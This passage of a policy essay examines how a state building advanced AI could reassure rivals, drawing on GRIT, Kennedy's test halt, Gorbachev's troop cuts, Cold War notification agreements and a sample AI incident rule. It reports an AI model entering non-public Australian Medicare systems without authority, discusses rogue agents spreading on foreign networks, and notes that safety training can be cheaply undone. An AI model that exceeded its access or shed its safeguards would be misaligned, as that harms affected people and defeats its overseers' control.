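The second and third rules are in tension. A state that gets no response should keep making small gestures but should not make bigger ones. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn says each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the state taking it, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. A step that meets the first condition may fail the second, because the rival can also see that it is reversible.

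Osgood himself seems to have grown more worried about exploitation. Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher, notes that his 1980 list of ten criteria put much more weight on protecting the state that moves first. She also cites an objection by the scholar Nicholas Wheeler that resembles the power-shift problem: nothing in GRIT ensures that a partner who proves trustworthy on small matters will remain so as the stakes and the temptation to cheat rise.

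### What happened in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested GRIT with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both compete. Subjects played against a simulated opponent that followed a script.

In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979), 96 subjects played three blocks of ten rounds with a simulated player. In the middle block, the simulated player either cooperated half the time or announced and carried out a conciliatory strategy that included some retaliation. Subjects cooperated more with the conciliatory player, even when they chose second and could safely exploit its move. The difference lasted into the final block, when the simulated player cooperated every time.

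This result left open whether the announcements and retaliation mattered, or whether any friendlier player would have done as well. In *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983) compared GRIT with unconditional cooperation and with tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. They first sorted their 87 subjects into cooperators and competitors. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT.

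Moving first also invited exploitation. Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, described the game to 80 subjects as an arms race and gave them six choices instead of two. GRIT again drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, especially when the simulated player could explain itself, but subjects also took advantage of it more often. Explicit communication reduced deception.

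These experiments support Osgood's advice to explain each step and to retaliate when exploited. But a player who lost a round could recover in the next one, whereas a rival that expects the builder to gain a decisive strategic advantage may have no later chance to recover.

### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests, 1963

The best-known unilateral initiative began on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In *American University Commencement*, Kennedy (1963) announced new talks on a nuclear test ban and said the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so".

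The Soviet Union responded quickly. Clinton St. Quarterly reports that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to strategic bomber production within five days. On 2 July, 22 days after the speech, he publicly offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. American, British and Soviet representatives signed a treaty banning these tests on 5 August. Bunn adds that the two superpowers reciprocally cut their defence budgets, their production of nuclear material for weapons, and their front-line troops in central Europe.

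The United States gave up very little by halting atmospheric tests. According to the State Department's *220. Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, an internal account from 1963, Kennedy announced the halt partly because officials expected the Soviet Union to begin another series of atmospheric tests soon, while the United States would not be ready for one until the summer of 1964. An aggressive American government would therefore also have had good reason to make the offer. Documents listed by the State Department also show that officials met on 18 June, eight days after the speech, to discuss test preparations that included atmospheric tests overseas.

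The halt also did not reduce either side's ability to attack. Burr and Montford conclude in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) that the treaty helped the superpowers develop their arsenals by making underground tests routine. The main harm to Kennedy was political. Craig Hosmer, a Republican spokesman on test-ban policy, called the announcements a "soft policy" and predicted that begging Moscow for a treaty would be fruitless (Press, *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed*, 1963).

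The speech may have helped change Soviet minds. Khrushchev had refused to consider a limited ban until late that spring, and he later called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. Burr and Montford write that the speech, along with secret messages between the leaders, "broke the ice". But they also describe other motives. The Cuban crisis had frightened both governments, the public feared radioactive fallout, and Soviet leaders worried that West Germany might obtain nuclear weapons. The State Department's *338. Editorial Note* quotes Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, who thought Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign so that China would be alone in refusing. The treaty also required little trust, since it needed no inspectors on Soviet soil.

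It is unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and Bidgood found it listed twice in Kennedy's papers, although one copy came from a member of the public in Michigan. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said decades later that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

By autumn relations had stopped improving. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, blamed public hopes that were rising too fast, objections from West Germany and the approaching American election. The Soviet Union had started to offer its own initiatives, and Washington had to respond or spoil the new mood.

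An earlier halt suggests that unilateral steps can also work through public pressure, even when the rival doesn't trust them. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, just after finishing one series and just before the United States was due to start another. President Eisenhower dismissed this as a gimmick, but world opinion put Washington under such pressure that within five months he offered a one-year halt of his own. The resulting moratorium lasted until 1 September 1961, when Khrushchev resumed testing during the Berlin crisis. The United States had let its preparations lapse and did not test in the atmosphere again until the following spring, which illustrates why Osgood wanted the initiator to keep up its strength.

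### Gorbachev's troop cuts, 1988

Mikhail Gorbachev gave up much more. On 7 December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total, within two years. It would also remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft from its forces in Europe.

The kind of forces Gorbachev cut mattered as much as the number. He promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them, and to pull out assault-landing and river-crossing units. NATO had long feared that Soviet armour would cross Germany before reinforcements could arrive from America, and an army needs these forces for such an attack. Giving them up would have weakened a government planning to invade much more than one that only wanted to defend itself. Western governments could also watch the tanks leave.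 The cuts made a surprise attack harder, but it remained possible because the Soviet Union and its allies still had far more tanks than NATO.

American officials took months to change their minds. President George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989 and ordered a long policy review. That month his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television that the Cold War was not over and suggested that Gorbachev was using a peace offensive to divide the Western allies. In May, Bush spoke of moving "beyond containment" and proposed equal limits on American and Soviet troops in Europe. Confidence grew further that autumn, when Soviet troops stayed in their barracks while communist governments fell across eastern Europe. In November 1990, NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons.

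Some scholars attribute the Soviet retreat to economic weakness. Growth had stalled, military spending took perhaps 15 to 20% of national output, and the country was falling behind in technology, so they think almost any Soviet leader would eventually have had to make cuts. Others emphasise Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and whose advisers thought that Soviet forces were frightening the West into arming. Both explanations can be true, because a poor economy can make a government look for savings while its leaders decide where to find them.

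The reason for the cuts matters to a rival trying to read the signal. If poverty forced them, they revealed little about the government's intentions, because an aggressive government would have made them too, but they still removed tanks that an aggressor would have needed. If the cuts came from a new leader's beliefs, they revealed more, but a successor could hold different beliefs. Disbanding divisions gave some protection against that, because a successor would have needed time and money to rebuild them, and other countries would have seen the rebuilding.

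### The withdrawals of tactical nuclear weapons, 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 2,150 in all, mainly artillery shells and warheads for the Lance missile. The United States would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. Bush invited the Soviet Union to do the same, and Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October.

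Both sides acted quickly. By May 1992 Russia had brought home the tactical warheads stationed in other former Soviet republics, and by July the United States had completed its own withdrawals. A treaty covering thousands of small, easily hidden warheads might have taken years to negotiate. Without a treaty, however, neither side had agreed to inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of failing to carry out some of its promises.

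The withdrawals reduced both sides' ability to fight a nuclear war on a battlefield, and also the danger that a local commander or a thief might set off a nuclear weapon. They did much less to prevent a deliberate attack, because each side kept thousands of long-range warheads and the United States kept nuclear bombs for aircraft in Europe.

Bidgood counts Bush's initiative as a use of GRIT, and its form fits Osgood's plan well. But Bush was hardly trying to win over a deeply suspicious enemy. The two countries had signed a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons in July, and hard-liners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August. American officials feared that a disintegrating Soviet Union would lose control of its warheads, and wanted Gorbachev to collect them while he still could. Many of the American weapons had also lost their purpose. After Germany united and the Warsaw Pact dissolved,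 missiles and shells based in western Germany could hit little besides Germany and newly friendly states. The speed of the response is therefore weak evidence of how fast a unilateral step can win over a frightened rival.

### Respect for sovereignty in model specifications

An AI builder could imitate Kennedy by, say, publishing every software flaw it found in water-plant controllers for six months and inviting its rival to do the same. This would be useful in itself and easy to copy, but the builder could still keep the flaws it found in other systems secret. Patell and Guest look for measures that would constrain the builder more. Some of their proposals, written for the United States, depend on a legislature that can defy the executive.

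One proposal is to add a clause to the model specification, a document in which a developer sets out how it intends an AI system to behave. The clause would direct the model to refuse to help violate other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to respect, for example in the United Nations Charter. Developers would then train the model to comply, for instance by rewarding responses that human raters judge consistent with the specification.

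The clause would place almost no burden on an aggressive builder while it waited to attack. The builder could keep a second version of the model trained without the clause, or remove the restriction when it was ready. Patell and Guest cite research showing that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply undo this kind of training. The government could make removal slower and easier to notice by requiring a public process for changing the specification, minimising access to unrestricted versions and auditing their use. But these rules would place only a small burden on an aggressor, and a secret programme could ignore them.

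Funding research on making models follow their specifications would also be weak evidence that a buildup is defensive. Developers and governments want obedient models anyway, so an aggressive builder would fund the same research.

Suppose a stabilization system finds a rogue agent in a foreign data centre and the local government refuses to act. Shutting the agent down could violate that country's sovereignty, but leaving it alone could endanger everyone. A clause with a broad emergency exception would permit the very intrusions that a rival fears. A narrower clause could allow action only with the host government's consent, which would be more reassuring but would somewhat limit the system's defensive reach.

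### Legal limits on first strikes and covert action

Patell and Guest also suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes, by which they mean pre-emptive attacks designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The US Constitution requires Congress to approve a formal war, but presidents have often used "limited" force without its approval. Under the War Powers Resolution, they must report to Congress within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves. Government lawyers have avoided these limits by arguing that air strikes in Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities", and that strikes in Syria in 2018 did not amount to war in the constitutional sense.

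A new law could require the president to consult Congress, or get its approval, before using force against a foreign state. An aggressive president would then have to either break the law openly or persuade legislators, who might object or leak the plan. Either course could spoil a surprise attack. But the law would need careful wording to cover attacks carried out by AI. One bill, introduced in 2014 and never enacted, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. A law with that wording might not cover an AI-run cyberattack, which could involve no soldiers and end within an hour.

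Covert action deserves particular attention because a cyberattack is easy to disown. The president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action starts and within 48 hours of approving it. But in "extraordinary circumstances" the president can inform only the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both houses and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. A president who gives no prior notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion", which the law does not define. After 180 days, the president can keep withholding information from the full committees by telling the Gang of Eight that those circumstances persist.

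Congress could replace "timely" with a fixed number of days, repeal the 180-day exception and extend notice to the committees that oversee the armed forces and foreign affairs. Patell and Guest expect such changes to make a secret attack more politically damaging at home. A foreign rival could read the new law, but it could not watch a classified briefing or tell whether one had taken place.

Repealing such a law would require a vote in both houses, which would give rivals some warning, but a new legal opinion might be enough to evade it. The law would also not restrain a president whose legislature wanted the attack. A no-first-strike policy in a presidential memorandum or in the military's rules of engagement would be weaker, because the next president could withdraw it without a vote.

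### More oversight of secret programmes

The most alarming AI-derived weapons would probably belong to Special Access Programs, which protect the US Defense Department's most sensitive technology. Some of these programmes have "waived" status, which lets the department leave certain information out of its reports and brief only a few people on each relevant congressional committee, such as the chair and the senior member of the opposing party.

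The department could stop granting waivers to AI-derived programmes, or Congress could ban such waivers by law. Patell and Guest also suggest a public commitment to use such weapons only in response to aggression, and a diplomatic role for the under secretary who helps oversee these programmes. An aggressive government would lose some secrecy, because more people would learn what it was building and could object, but it would keep all its weapons. If the department ended the waivers through internal policy, it could also resume them without consulting anyone, perhaps without a rival noticing.

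### Chips that another country could seize

Placing AI chips abroad is the proposal closest to Gorbachev's withdrawal of tanks, because it moves hardware that others can count. Patell and Guest propose it as a form of escrow. They point out that an ordinary deposit must eventually go back to the owner, so an aggressive builder could wait for the refund and then attack. Chips avoid this problem because the builder could house a large number of them permanently in a country over which it had little control and still use them remotely to train and run its models. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

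An aggressor's losses would depend mostly on how many chips it kept at home. If 30% of its computing power were abroad, a seizure would leave it with 70%, which might be plenty for an attack. Keeping 80% abroad would restrain it much more, but the builder's defences might then fail if the host cut it off by mistake. New chips also make old ones less valuable, so the builder would have to keep replacing the chips it kept abroad. It could weaken the arrangement by sending its best new chips elsewhere.

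A suitable host would be hard to find, because it would have to resist pressure from a very powerful builder without being so friendly to the rival that it might seize the chips on a pretext. The builder would also have to protect its models from theft, since running them on those chips would require storing the weights there. And an aggressive builder might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today, and they present escrow as an option for a time when the risk of preventive war looks much greater.

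Another option is to return a deposit some years after the builder reaches a specified level of AI capability. This would give the rival a period of relative safety in which to catch up or negotiate. The deposit could grow with the builder's economy, or consist of things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

### When a reassurance reveals a weapon

A reassurance can also make a rival more afraid. If the Pentagon suddenly tightened the rules for secret AI-derived weapons, officials in Beijing might reasonably wonder what it had just built. Patell and Guest raise this objection to changing Special Access Programs and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. They still expect the benefits of the Special Access Program changes to outweigh the risk, because new rules are better evidence of some novel military technology than of one that would give a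 decisive strategic advantage.

Whether they are right depends on what the rival already believes. In the earlier example, raising the rival's estimate of the chance of dominance from 30% to 60% lowered the suspicion it could tolerate from 67% to 33%. If a new oversight law caused that rise while lowering the rival's actual suspicion from 50% to 40%, the rival would go from holding back to attacking.

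A builder can keep its rules from revealing much about its AI by adopting them before it has anything to hide and writing them to cover all weapons. But early rules that don't mention AI will do less to calm a rival that specifically fears AI. If the rival already knows about the weapon, the builder has less to give away and can be more explicit.

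## Advance notification and incident channels

Rivals will see some of what a builder does whether or not it tells them. Satellites can photograph a new data centre, and network operators will notice unfamiliar traffic. The builder can explain such activity to rivals before it starts, so that they don't mistake an exercise for an attack. The superpowers agreed to give such notice about their ships, armies and missiles when they trusted each other very little. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed in principle to something similar for AI.

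### What notice can and cannot show

Advance notice helps a rival tell routine activity from preparation for an attack, but it doesn't change the builder's capabilities. A builder that announces a test still has the same model afterward. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) distinguishes confidence-building measures from arms control on the same ground, since only arms control relies on agreed limits and reductions.

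Suppose a rival thinks there is a 3% chance in any given month that the builder is preparing a cyberattack. An attack would always produce a burst of strange traffic, but the builder's exercises also produce one in a tenth of peaceful months. If the rival sees a burst, its suspicion rises to 24%, above the 20% at which it would attack in the earlier example. Now suppose the builder gives notice of 95% of its exercises, and an attacker would risk sending a false notice only half the time. A burst that follows a notice raises suspicion only to 14%, so the rival does not attack, while a burst without notice raises it to 76%.

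The second figure is useful if the builder is attacking, but it also makes a clerical mistake dangerous. With these numbers, the builder would forget to announce a peaceful exercise about once every 17 years. The first figure holds only if attackers are reluctant to lie. If every attacker disguised its preparations as an exercise, the notices would be worthless, because a burst after a notice would leave suspicion at 25%.

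Attackers have often disguised their preparations as military exercises. Warsaw Pact troops held exercises in and around Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1968 before invading it in August. Egypt's army exercised so often beside the Suez Canal that Israeli intelligence took the preparations of October 1973 for another drill. Long advance notice of exercises makes this deception harder, because the other side can use the time to prepare for a possible attack.

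### The hotline and the rules at sea

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled giving his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. On 20 June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It carried text by teleprinter rather than voice, over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of interpreting errors.

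During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty. President Johnson used the Washington-Moscow hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Soviet commanders nearby might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

The 1963 hotline agreement did not oblige either the United States or the Soviet Union to send a message. In 1971 the two governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems if these created a risk of nuclear war. The 1971 agreement is probably the closest Cold War precedent for an AI incident channel, since it covers events the reporting government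 did not intend.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement on 25 May 1972 to deal with a more everyday danger, the frequent harassment between their warships. In May 1967, the American destroyer Walker had collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Under the agreement, captains had to stay clear of the other side's formations and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at its ships. Each navy would broadcast warnings of dangerous activities on the high seas, as a rule three to five days ahead. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

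After the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, serious incidents became rarer, and the two navies kept meeting even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan soured most other contacts. In 1985 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success". It worked partly because captains could see violations for themselves and both navies had ships to lose. But it didn't reduce either fleet, and its rules could not settle political disputes. In February 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about whether foreign warships could pass through Soviet territorial waters.

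### Helsinki and the exercise it would have missed

In the Helsinki Final Act, signed in August 1975, 35 states agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead and to state each one's purpose, the countries taking part, the number of troops, the area and the dates. The commitment was voluntary, and on Soviet territory it applied only within 250 kilometres of the western frontier.

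Governments mostly gave the notices, though some gave very little information. NATO members often announced exercises that were too small to require notice. In September 1981 the Soviet Union announced Zapad-81, an exercise of about 100,000 troops, but left out its name and the number of troops. The United States called this a violation. Poland's communist government was then facing the independent trade union Solidarity, so neighbouring countries especially wanted to know the size of a Soviet exercise nearby.

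The Helsinki threshold also rested on the assumption that frightening exercises would involve large numbers of troops. In November 1983 NATO staff held Able Archer 83, in which headquarters practised the steps from conventional to nuclear war. It involved sending messages and moving very few soldiers, so it fell far below the threshold. The exercise came two months after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and shortly before new American missiles were due to arrive in West Germany. Soviet intelligence officers had been under orders since 1981 to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. During the exercise, Soviet commanders raised the readiness of some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland.

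Historians still dispute how close this came to war. American intelligence agencies judged in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. A 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, kept secret until 2015, concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles, working from Soviet-bloc archives, argued in 2020 that there had been no war scare of that kind and that Soviet officials recognised the exercise as an exercise.

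The evidence that some Soviet aircraft went on alert during NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983 is stronger than the evidence that anyone in Moscow was close to ordering a strike. The case for advance notice holds even if no one was. British officials who reviewed the episode in 1984 considered proposing that NATO routinely tell the Soviet Union about exercises that simulated nuclear operations. The AI equivalent of such an exercise would be a test in which a model rehearses shutting down a foreign power grid on a simulated network. The test would need no troops and perhaps a few hundred chips, so a rule that counts only chips would miss it.

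### Tighter rules in 1986 and 1988

The Stockholm Document of September 1986 doubled the notice period and lowered the thresholds. It also extended the rules across European Russia to the Urals and gave states a right to inspect suspicious activities on the ground. A May 1988 agreement covered long-range missile launches.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Missile launches, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
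| **What requires notice** | Manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops | Activities with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; landings and parachute drops with at least 3,000 troops | Any launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine |
| **How long before** | 21 days | 42 days | 24 hours |
| **Main gap** | Voluntary, and most Soviet territory exempt | Surprise alerts | Gives no limit on the number of missiles |

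Each Stockholm state also had to circulate a calendar of the coming year's activities by 15 November. It could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops that was missing from the calendar, and exercises of more than 75,000 needed still earlier warning. These clauses also restrained governments a little, because one that suddenly wanted a huge exercise had to wait. The one large exception was that commanders could still call a surprise alert to test their own troops, and the government then gave notice only when the troops began to move.

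The 1988 missile notices contain the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The two governments exchange them through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 24-hour offices in Washington and Moscow that they agreed to set up in 1987. This arrangement has outlasted more ambitious ones. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START arms treaty in 2023, it said it would continue to send launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

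An advance notice is useless if it doesn't reach the people watching for an attack. Norway told Russia and other countries in advance about a scientific rocket it launched on 25 January 1995, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, who saw something resembling a missile from an American submarine. President Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase from which a Russian president can authorise a nuclear strike, and several minutes passed before officers decided that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

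It is hard to say how far these measures changed the course of the Cold War. States complied better with the Stockholm rules than with the Helsinki ones, but they did so while Gorbachev was withdrawing from confrontation anyway. In a 1996 study for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, Marie-France Desjardins warned that enthusiasts were overselling confidence-building measures, since governments tend to accept them when relations are already improving. The evidence is strongest for the narrow agreements on ships and missiles, which survived periods of bad relations.

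The successor to the Stockholm rules failed to prevent a major war. In February 2022, Ukraine invoked a clause requiring Russia to explain within 48 hours why its troops were massed around Ukraine. Russia did not answer, and said publicly that the troops were on exercises. It invaded on 24 February. Ukraine's partners gained nothing from the rules except another reason to suspect Russia.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

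The United States and China have less practice with notification and incident channels, and some of their attempts have gone badly. Lim and Kok recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on the risks of AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but not on a way to show that either side was keeping to it. The two governments discussed a formal AI dialogue when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but did not set one up then.

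That spring an AI error reportedly came close to causing a clash at sea. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, relays a CNN story of 18 September about the episode. American special-operations analysts had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN cited four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has connected the episode with the talks that followed. An incident channel might not have helped, since the analysts did not know they had an incident to report, but a telephone call to ask about the ship might have.

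Two days after the CNN report, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York, where the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade and finance officials can start talks, but they do not run the cyber units whose activity a rival is most likely to misread.

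After Trump and Xi met in Washington, both governments announced the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House used its preferred term, "super intelligence", where Beijing wrote AI, and promised the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing said "in" November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. If the memorandum produces a line between commanders, that line may matter more than the AI channel in a fast-moving cyber crisis.

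The negotiators left the hard questions for later. A person on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the account gives its own sensible list of those specifics: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Huxiu identifies a further disagreement over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, since China does not want Washington to set the definition alone.

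It is unclear whether the November round took place. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, the governments had not announced a date. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert.

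Trump and Xi then met for about an hour on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention the dialogue or the channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails that does not appear in the Chinese account. The same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. None of these accounts reports a decision on thresholds, staffing or follow-up.

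The security scholar Erica Lonergan argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that the September agreement's dialogue and channel will neither restrain AI development in either country nor change the balance of power between them. Neither arrangement has enforcement or verification mechanisms. She therefore treats them as voluntary, non-binding confidence-building measures that might reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

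In terms of the signalling models, an aggressive government would accept such an agreement as readily as a restrained one, so rivals learn almost nothing about a government's type from its acceptance. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University whom Lim and Kok interviewed, sees an advantage in this, because the two countries can set up an incident channel without first trusting each other, as long as they recognise that they share some vulnerabilities.

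### A sample rule for a stabilization system

A rule for a stabilization system could take its timing from the Cold War agreements but needs different triggers. In the version below, the 42 days come from Stockholm and the 24-hour confirmation from the missile agreement. The other numbers are starting points for negotiation.

| Event | When the builder gives notice | What the notice contains |
|---|---|---|
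| **Training run** of more than 10^25 operations for a model that the system will use | 30 days before the start | Purpose, size to the nearest power of ten, expected months of start and finish, responsible agency |
| **Deployment on a foreign network** | 42 days before | Host country and proof of its consent, what the software can observe, whether it can stop other programs |
| **Major capability gain**, meaning that a model passes an agreed test that all earlier models failed | 72 hours after the result, and 14 days before the system uses the model | Name of the test, success rate, planned use |
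| **Test or exercise** that touches live networks or rehearses an attack | 14 days before, with confirmation 24 hours before | Start time, duration, networks involved, how to recognise the traffic |
| **Incident** in which a model acts on a foreign network without authority | Within 1 hour of discovery, with an update after 6 hours | Affected systems, what the builder knows and does not know, steps under way, a named contact |

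Five further clauses would make the table work:

1. Every November the builder circulates a calendar of the coming year's planned training runs, deployments and exercises.
2. Each side keeps a duty officer at the channel day and night, with a direct line to someone who can halt the system. The receiving officer acknowledges every message within 30 minutes, and the two offices exchange a test message daily.
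3. If a rogue agent is spreading, the builder may act first on a network whose owner consents. It gives notice when it begins and a full explanation within 48 hours.
4. The rival may ask about any activity it finds suspicious, announced or not, and the builder must reply within 48 hours.
5. Technical staff from both sides meet every year to review complaints and update the thresholds, as the two navies did.

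The builder would also need a domestic law requiring companies to report incidents to the duty officer, because private firms lead AI development, as Fujimoto and Benz note, and a government cannot notify rivals of incidents it doesn't know about. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patient records. According to a November 2026 article in Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the Australian government learned of the breach only in September. Under the sample rule, it would have heard within an hour of the discovery. If a model had entered a Chinese ministry's systems in the same way, three months of silence would have made the breach look like espionage.

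### Four ways the rule could fail

Vague triggers are the most likely failure, because negotiators can agree on a phrase such as "serious incident" without agreeing on what it means. Each government will then report what it finds convenient. EconoTimes cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack. But a builder can plan around precise triggers. It could split one large training run into two that each fall below the threshold, or use better algorithms to get a stronger model from a smaller run. The capability trigger is meant to catch such a model, but the builder runs the tests and could delay them.

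If the builder reports too much, the important notices are hard to spot among the trivial ones. A defensive system might patch thousands of foreign machines in a day. Even 40 notices a day, at ten minutes each, would take one analyst nearly seven hours to read. A builder with something to hide could describe a new intrusion tool in the same dull language as the other 39 notices. The sample rule limits the problem by requiring notice of each deployment but not of the repairs that follow, although this gives the builder some room to change what its software does after installation.

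A channel can also work and still get no answer. An official without instructions may not pick up, and a government may refuse a call to show its anger. Daily test messages guard against broken equipment and absent staff, but not against a decision not to answer. The builder should therefore send the facts in writing with the first alert, without waiting for a conversation. The receiving office must also pass the alert to the people watching the networks, which is the step where the Norwegian notice failed in 1995. Speed matters more for AI than it did for troop movements. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's simulated network took 15.4 hours, so a warning within the first hour could still help a defender, but one held for a day in a foreign ministry would arrive too late.

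Advance notice can also help a saboteur. A rival considering preventive action would like to know when and where an important training run will start. A criminal group, or a rogue agent with a leaked notice, could use 42 days' warning of a deployment to move elsewhere. The sample rule therefore leaves out the location of data centres and gives only the months of a training run. But an honest rival often needs those same details to check the notice. When the United States announces a missile launch, Russia can watch for the missile at the stated time and place. If the builder announces only that it will train a defensive model some time in the spring, its rival can check almost nothing.

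The conflict is sharpest when a builder announces capability gains. An honest notice that a model can now break into hardened networks may still make the rival think the builder is more likely to achieve dominance. The rival would then have 14 days to act before the model entered service. A builder that expects sabotage has the most reason to stay silent about its largest advances, which rivals most need to know about.

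## Hard limits on what the system can do

Unlike advance notice, a hard limit reduces the harm that the builder could do. In the earlier example, the rival thought aggression was 50% likely but did not attack, because a limit had cut its worst loss from 100 to 30.

That result depends on the limit holding. An aggressive builder might attempt a breakout, abandoning the limit fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. Suppose the rival gives such a builder a 25% chance of succeeding. Its expected loss from an aggressive builder is 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 100, or 47.5. Since attacking still means a loss of 20, the rival can tolerate only a 42% chance that the builder is aggressive, so it attacks after all. To prevent the attack, the builder would have to bring the chance of a successful breakout below one in seven. A limit therefore reassures rivals most when undoing it takes a long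 time and they can watch it happen.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The superpowers once accepted limits of this kind on a defensive weapon. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Each side feared, for the reason Jervis gave, that a nationwide missile defence would free the other to strike first. The treaty therefore banned missile defence of a country's whole territory and "a base for such a defense".

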